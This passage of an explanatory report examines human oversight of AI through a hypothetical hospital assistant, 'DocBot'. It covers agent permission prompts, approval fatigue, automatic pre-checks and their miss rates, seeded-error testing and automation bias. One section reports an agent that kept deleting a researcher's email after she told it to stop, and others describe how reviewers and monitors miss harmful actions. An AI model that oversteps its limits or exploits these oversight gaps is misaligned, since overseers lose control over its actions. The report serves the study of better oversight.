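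Suppose the hospital uses forcing only on plans that DocBot refers because it is unsure, and that 60% of these are right. Among 1,000 such plans, doctors would correct 76 more and spoil 30 more, a net gain of 46. At 30 seconds each, this would take a little over eight hours, or about 11 minutes per additional right plan. Buçinca and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues both propose this kind of selective use, though neither team tested it. The doctor's first answer can also be brief. Naming a drug before seeing DocBot's choice takes a few seconds, while writing a full plan would take nearly as long as working without AI.

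The time spent asking for the doctor's judgement first is easiest to justify when the doctor can check the disputed fact or has information DocBot lacks, such as new examination findings, and hardest to justify when DocBot is reliably better and the doctor has no way to settle a disagreement.

Another reason to ask doctors first is to keep them in practice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessments may help preserve diagnostic skill, which doctors could lose by relying on AI. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. If they are right, asking first would be useful even when it doesn't improve the current decision, so the hospital need not limit it to doubtful cases. It could have doctors answer first on, say, one in ten ordinary plans, chosen at random. Doctors would keep practising on the full range of patients, and the hospital would regularly get independent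 answers to compare with DocBot's.

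## Sustaining attention and skill, and approving what agents do

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, and the AI only gave advice. Doctors at BetterTogether will review plans every working day for years. The hospital may also let DocBot work as an agent that orders tests, books scans and sends prescriptions to the pharmacy. If a doctor approves a bad plan and notices the mistake before treatment starts, the agent may already have sent the prescription, and the patient may have collected it.

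### How an agent asks for permission

Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public developer interface were for software engineering. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally read files freely but asked before changing them or running most commands. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and asks when it needs to go outside it, for example to reach the internet. Users can approve one action or, as OpenAI explains, every action of that type for the rest of the session.

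The user has to review both the finished work and the actions the agent takes to produce it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have studied these two kinds of review separately, so it is unclear whether people who read an agent's code carefully are equally careful about what they let it do.

A permission prompt usually shows only the next action, which can look harmless out of context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoices several steps earlier.

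In one study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
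| The same facts, arranged around a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's benefit is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

In real use, far fewer than half of an agent's requests are harmful. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop about three more harmful actions with the summary than with the short description. They would also block about 58 more safe actions and take nearly five hours longer. The summary is worth using if the agent could delete patients' records, but not if the worst it could do is misname a file.

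### Why attention falls

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts, since careful users would also approve about 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

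Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which it takes as a sign that they read plans more closely. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they notice more danger.

An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers gives more direct evidence. Each tester worked on a coding task, and one permission prompt partway through displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. Testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

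Fatigue can explain only part of this result, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five out of six dangerous commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and developers probably guard their own projects better. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through them fastest, which would exaggerate the decline.

Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a script doesn't tell the user what the script will do. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says fatigue gets worse when engineers run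 several agents at once and have to switch between their prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users who keep approving an agent's requests may be acting out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than increased trust. A company that counts approvals as evidence of trust could therefore give an agent more freedom just when its users are paying the least attention.

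Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead.

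That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The figures don't show how many harmful actions people stopped in time. Interrupting may also be too slow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's email, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and kept going when she told it to stop.

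### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval fatigue is part of a larger problem. To supervise an agent, a person needs to know what it is doing, understand the work and think critically about each request. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, so when an agent takes over, they get less practice, lose track of the details and become worse at judging its requests.

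This extends Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial plants to people who approve an agent's actions. The approver is often the user who wants the task finished, so they have a reason to say yes. An agent can also produce plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can read them.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs authority to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often, which gives the objection some support, though this may partly be because people who keep using the product differ from those who give up.

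Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The reply is that these would help, but people need attention and judgement to use them. A clearer log is little use to a reviewer who is too tired to read it, and a better interface can't replace time off.

The last objection is that better training will make agents reliable enough to work without human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's approvals can build the effects of poor oversight into the agents. Their reply doesn't fully answer a more modest objection: even when an agent is imperfect, human approval is a poor safeguard if an automatic check catches more of the agent's mistakes than a distracted person would.

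The evidence for the argument is uneven. The Anthropic experiment directly measured a fall in attention within a session, but a break might reverse that. The most direct evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from doctors using image-recognition software, not from people supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity during assisted work doesn't show that people have become less able to work alone. None of this evidence comes from a study that followed people supervising agents for months and measured whether they got worse at it, although the argument gives good reason to run one.

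### Four ways to ask less often

Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the number of approvals.

| Remedy | What the person still reviews | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for consequential actions | Costly or irreversible actions | Correct judgement of which actions are consequential |
| Review in batches | A plan or a finished set of changes | An agent that follows the plan, or changes that people can undo |
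| Limits set in advance | Requests to go beyond the limits | Limits that are narrow enough |
| Automatic pre-checks | Whatever the check can't settle | A check that recognises harm and knows what the user has authorised |

Asking for approval only before consequential actions could eliminate most prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its developer interface were irreversible, so a prompt for those alone would appear about once in every 125 actions. That estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, which it made without full knowledge of the customers' systems. Reversibility is also an incomplete test of which actions need approval, because an agent that reads a patient's private notes may do harm without changing anything.

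An agent can also decide when to ask for human input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. Letting the agent decide reduces the need for fixed rules, but it may not ask at the right moments.

Batching approvals lets people judge related actions together. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can edit and approve the whole plan before work begins. Developers can also let an agent finish a set of edits and then review them all at once, but this works only if they can undo the changes. An agent may depart from an approved plan when something unexpected happens, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do.

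Technical limits have reduced the number of approval prompts. Anthropic found that a sandbox cut them by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, and Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. The percentages differ partly because the tools prompted users at different rates before sandboxing.

Rules that users write themselves are less dependable. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Yan tested simpler rules with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and the third group chose "allow", "ask" or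 "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than people who had to approve every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

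Automatic pre-checks use a second AI model to judge the agent's actions. New Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used one by default since August 2026. The check is based on what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

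*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check at OpenAI. In its illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the check, which approves 713 and denies seven. The agent finds another way to continue after four of the denials and asks the user after the other three, so the user answers three prompts instead of 720. In tests with artificial cases, the check denied 90.3% of actions that went too far. The paper warns that the check doesn't guarantee security.

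Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. An earlier version did somewhat worse on real cases from inside the company, missing 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what staff had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. The company advises careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

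People sometimes do at least as well as an automatic check. In Yan's experiment, those who reviewed every action blocked about 5.6 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the automatic reviewer, though this small gap may be due to chance. They had only 18 requests to consider and no work of their own to finish, unlike a programmer facing hundreds of prompts a day.

### When fewer prompts catch more harm

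In an invented example, a reviewer gets 200 prompts a day and catches 50% of the harmful requests. The developers add a filter that selects 20 prompts, which contain 90% of the harmful requests. With fewer to read, the reviewer catches 80% of those. The share of all harmful requests that the reviewer catches is:

share caught = share selected × share caught among those selected = 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

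The reviewer used to approve 50 out of 100 harmful requests. Now 10 go ahead without reaching the reviewer and the reviewer approves another 18, so 28 get through.

The filter and the reviewer both have to perform well. The filter makes the result worse if the reviewer catches less than about 56% of the harmful requests it selects. The same happens if the reviewer still catches 80% but the filter selects only 60% of the harmful requests, because the share caught falls to 48%.

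The assumption that attention will rise from 50% to 80% needs testing. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, when fatigue should have been low. If a filter sent reviewers 90% of dangerous commands and kept their catch rate at 17%, they would catch about 15% of the total, hardly more than the 13.6% caught without it. Reviewers also need prompts they can understand, enough time to read them and a reason to care about the outcome.

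Having a person review everything an automatic check allows may add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. The check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A specialist who knew the system might do better, but the company would have to pay that person to read a very large number of harmless requests.

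A sensible arrangement for BetterTogether would combine several remedies. DocBot could prepare drafts freely in a sandbox, and an automatic check could block orders that conflict with the patient's record. Doctors could review routine test orders in batches before DocBot sends them, but they would approve each prescription separately, with the patient's allergies and latest results on the same screen. The hospital would still have to measure whether doctors caught more errors this way.

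### Measuring the loss of skill

A shorter list of prompts helps only if the reviewer can still judge them. The most direct measurement of skill loss comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they routinely used AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards.

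*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classifies this kind of result as a signal that needs further testing. The study that found the drop compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of it. Even if AI caused the drop, doctors might have lost skill or might have just become less watchful when the software was off, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

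AI may still do more good than harm in this task. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which it raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points while doctors were using it. If the smaller gain and the six-point loss applied to the same doctors, they would find more adenomas overall as long as they used AI in more than about 40% of colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different hospitals.

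Loss of skill matters for a reviewer even if the AI is always on, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone will probably also catch fewer of the ones the AI misses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, enforced breaks and shorter shifts. Breaks and shorter shifts may restore attention but are unlikely to restore a lost skill. Rotation can help with both if it includes unassisted work, but moving a doctor from one approval screen to another would not provide that practice.

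The hospital should test whether the practice is enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period. A single doctor would need years to do that many, and a small department might not notice the decline. Hospitals could pool their results. They could also test doctors on recorded cases, which would be quicker but would measure only part of the skill.

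### Making review work that people can keep doing

Reviewers also need a reason to stay interested. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades.

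The researchers combined these findings with SMART, a model from organisational psychology. In this model, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connects them to others and makes tolerable demands. People whose work lacks these qualities may lose the will to look for errors, even if they know how to find them.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, then followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides their usual work of teaching statistics and grading exercises, the tutors had to read at least five conversations each week between students and an AI learning assistant, and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. They read the conversations afterwards, so they couldn't stop a bad answer from reaching a student.

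The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed anything. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors also disagreed about what a good answer was, and one noticed that they had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in different conversations.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. They also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to make it explain less and give away less in its hints.

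The tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight and stayed the same for the other. However, all but one rated the task as no more connected to other people than before, or less connected, perhaps because the sharing page showed them what they had been missing. They were still unsure whether their work mattered, since the assistant had changed only once in response to it.

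The study had only eight tutors, about three weeks with the new interface and no comparison group, so it can't show how much each change helped. It also measured the tutors' experience rather than how many bad answers they found. Its most useful lesson is that Faas and colleagues could not solve some of the problems by improving the interface. For those, someone in charge has to decide what the AI should do and act on the reviewers' comments. BetterTogether could, for example, agree on what counts as an unsafe plan and tell doctors each month which of their overrides had led to a repair.

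### Seeded errors

A hospital can test directly whether its doctors still catch problems by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work they review. The Anthropic experiment used one in each session. If a doctor approved a plan with a seeded error, software could automatically stop it.

Suppose BetterTogether plants 30 errors in a month and its doctors catch 21, or 70%. The true catch rate may be quite different, because 30 is a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range:

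(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 21 errors caught out of 30, the interval runs from about 52% to 83%. The table shows how it narrows as n increases.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 52% to 83% |
| 120 | 84 | 61% to 77% |
| 480 | 336 | 66% to 74% |

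Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many planted errors. The hospital should therefore be slow to react to a single month's result. If the doctors catch only 15 of 30 errors the next month, the measured rate drops from 70% to 50%, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 11% of the time. Several poor months in a row would be much stronger evidence.

The formula also assumes that each result is independent. If one exhausted doctor misses most of the errors, the results will vary more than the formula predicts, so the hospital needs to spread the errors across doctors and times of day. If the hospital plants one error in every 100 plans, it needs 3,000 plans to test 30 errors. Ten doctors who each review 40 plans a day would take seven or eight working days to review them.

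Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. Seeded errors could also provide the feedback that the tutors described needing. Reviewers rarely learn whether they made the right decision, and a message straight after a seeded error would tell them. Seeding errors might also keep reviewers more alert, since they would know there was something to find.

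### The surveillance objection

Employers have to monitor reviewers to test them. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how long people spend on each review, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they seek more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could later use the data to judge performance. Doctors who fear this may hide the tiredness that the system was meant to detect.

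Measurement can also distort the work. If the hospital rewards long reviews, doctors may leave plans open on the screen while doing something else. If it rewards catching planted errors, they may reject anything slightly unusual, so the hospital must also count wrongly rejected plans.

BetterTogether could reduce the harm by telling doctors about the tests in advance, agreeing on the rules with them, and giving managers only group results. Each doctor could see their own results privately. But then managers couldn't tell which doctor needed help, and a doctor who kept missing dangerous errors might go on approving plans. The hospital could let an independent clinician see individual results and step in when patients are at risk, as long as it keeps those results out of decisions about pay and promotion.

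## Whether reviewers catch errors and improve decisions

BetterTogether will eventually learn from planted errors how well its own doctors review DocBot's plans. Until then, the hospital has to rely on how people have done elsewhere. In most experiments, people do better with AI than without it, but far fewer experiments have tested whether the AI alone would have done even better.

### The average result

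*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the evidence is largely about human review.

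The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people working alone. But people with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

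| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person and AI (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

This is a demanding comparison, because the researchers could see afterwards which of the two had done better, while a hospital has to choose in advance. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Approving or rejecting DocBot's plan is a decision task, while writing a plan with DocBot's help would be closer to a creative one.

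Results differed most between experiments in which the person outperformed the AI and those in which the AI outperformed the person. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

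By a rough calculation, people judged the AI's advice much better for bird pictures than for reviews. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, exactly one of them was right on about 36% of the bird pictures and 48% of the reviews. To reach their final scores, people must have sided with whichever was right in about 86% of those cases for birds, but only 60% for reviews. Always siding with the AI in those review cases would have been right 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

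Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is of little use for predicting their effect at any one hospital.

### Generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a second review limited to generative AI. AI agents find the papers, extract the results and update the averages. By October 2026 the review covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review.

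The pattern was the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. That interval overlaps the earlier one, so the larger loss doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. The 0.35 estimate also comes from only 171 results, about 9% of the total, because few researchers measured the AI alone.

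Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had divided the work in advance. Explanations were also associated with a larger gain over people working alone, which the 2024 review had not found. But the experiments that used explanations or divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers treat both findings as ideas to test.

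Online crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Many experiments on reliance recruit crowdworkers and may therefore understate how much professionals gain. But there were also signs that small studies exaggerate how much better people do with AI than alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the AI agents may have made errors that nobody has found.

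### Experts given wrong advice

An average can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez appraises, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but they still chose correctly only 46% of the time, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

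*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar test with nine readers of brain scans. Some scans carried a false AI mark for an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as clear without the mark and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear either way. Each experience level apparently had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experience fully protects against automation bias. The AI's output may also have been easier to check in this test, since a mark, unlike a category, shows the reader exactly where to look.

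AI training is a less certain protection than medical experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. The other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. According to Sánchez, the wrong advice still misled the trained doctors. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

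A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them.

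When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made the same mistake 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who didn't see it. Much of the agreement with wrong advice would probably have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. Across all consultations, doctors included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three 75% of the time with the AI and 62% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, neither group could look anything up, and at least one researcher was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

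A doctor who tends to make the same mistakes as DocBot won't catch them by paying closer attention, so the hospital would need a reviewer who makes different mistakes or has different information.

### Learning from what happens to patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice that an AI system is faulty when patients' results contradict it. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

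In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
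|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share given it | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share given it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the effective drug, the physicians judged its effect almost exactly right for the patients labelled less sensitive. They overrated it for the others, perhaps because they gave it to nearly all of them. Following the AI's label, the average physician left only about three of those 30 patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug and so to find out that the label was wrong.

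This doesn't explain the second experiment, in which the average physician left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and still rated a useless drug 47. So many patients recovered that the drug probably seemed to be working. Only the first experiment measured how reliable the physicians thought the AI was, and this belief did not affect how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues point out that the physicians had no other information to use, since the disease was invented and there was no medical history. Nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Following its labels at first was reasonable, but the ratings they gave after seeing 60 results are harder to defend.

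Feedback worked better in *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), an online experiment with 1,565 people. Participants estimated how many dots were in a picture, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up. For most participants the dots were always denser in the middle, so its estimates were much too low.

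Some participants saw which areas the algorithm had counted. They moved away from its advice, but their estimates were no more accurate, apparently because they realised the algorithm was wrong without knowing the right number. Others learned the true number after each picture, and their estimates improved. Participants who got both kinds of information did no better than those who got neither.

Another 302 people got both kinds of help, and some of their pictures had evenly spread dots, which made the algorithm accurate. They followed its advice more closely on those pictures. People can therefore learn when to rely on a system, at least when they can see why its accuracy changes and soon find out the right answer.

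The physicians in Vinas's experiments learned what happened after the choice they made, but not what would have happened after the other one, so they never found out which was right. Most feedback in a hospital is like this. If a patient recovers after taking an antibiotic DocBot recommended, the doctor can't tell whether the patient would have recovered without it. Planted errors and second opinions reveal more about DocBot's judgement. The dot experiment may overstate the benefit of feedback, because learning the true number of dots in one picture also gave people a good starting point for guessing the next.

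### Rejecting advice that is right

People who review the output of a very reliable AI system can make its decisions worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means making something worse by trying to improve it. The article lists studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and sports betting in which people with AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. Rieger and colleagues analysed the problem in a 2025 paper.

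The article suggests that reviewers want to contribute something, underestimate the AI and trust human judgement more. Approving everything can feel irresponsible, especially to someone legally accountable for the result. These explanations are plausible, but reviewers may also just be trying to find errors they can't recognise.

*The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome* describes an experiment whose results fit either explanation. Participants were told that a system was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or were given no figure. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it consistently. In the other groups, people and the system together were less accurate than the system alone.

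When people have to ask an AI for help, little of its ability may reach the final decision. Sánchez reports a trial of GPT-4, now an old model, in which physicians with access to it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) found that rejecting correct AI advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. Underreliance was also strong on MRI scans in the four medical studies by Campagner and colleagues, which covered more than 15,000 decisions. The odds that clinicians wrongly kept their own answer were about seven times the odds that they rightly switched to the AI's.

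The same reviewer can reject correct advice in some cases and accept wrong advice in others, so these findings need not conflict with the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists accepted so much wrong advice. The AI's accuracy affects which mistake does more damage. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the doctor's errors and the AI's are independent, and the doctor switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. The table shows the resulting errors in 1,000 invented yes-or-no cases.

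| AI's accuracy | Errors from rejecting right advice | Errors from accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 40 |
| 60% | 60 | 160 |

With the better AI, underreliance causes more than twice as many errors as overreliance, although the doctor behaves the same way in both rows. Experiments that plant many wrong suggestions will therefore tend to make overreliance look like the larger problem, while experiments with an accurate AI will tend to make underreliance look larger. A hospital needs to know DocBot's real error rate and how serious each kind of error is before deciding which kind to work on.

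Radiologists can also make mistakes when combining the AI's opinion with their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* found that they gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they make the same errors because both are reacting to the same shadow on the scan, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree. A doctor who wrongly assumes independence is therefore too confident when the AI agrees, while giving the AI too little weight makes the doctor too quick to dismiss it when it disagrees.

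### Where review has worked

The best-known success of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In-Mind cites the case as a promising example of oversight.

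The staff had heard the caller's account of what was happening to the child, which the score did not include. They were also doing their normal job, with real families and colleagues to consult. The study shows that they could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, but not that they caught most of the bad ones or that children were safer as a result.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists performed better when they had more context about the patient, but seeing the AI's predictions didn't always help. A hospital that wants better reviews might therefore gain more from showing reviewers the patient's history than from adding another explanation of the model.

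People can also improve decisions when they have the same information as the AI but make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined the diagnoses of people and AI models were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. But combining separate diagnoses is different from review, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. BetterTogether could come closer to this method by asking two doctors for independent answers on difficult cases, though this would take more of the doctors' time.

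The strongest evidence from everyday practice is a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others.

Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), which suggests that the reduced reading didn't cause more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that the combination improved on normal practice, but not how much the radiologists added to the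 AI.

### Why reviewers succeed or fail

The information a reviewer has seems to matter most. Hotline staff knew things that the score left out, while the physicians with the invented drug had only the AI's label and the patients' recoveries. The doctors who classified heart sounds with a failing AI also had little besides the recording and the AI's advice. A reviewer with no extra information can still help by interpreting the same evidence better, as people did with the birds.

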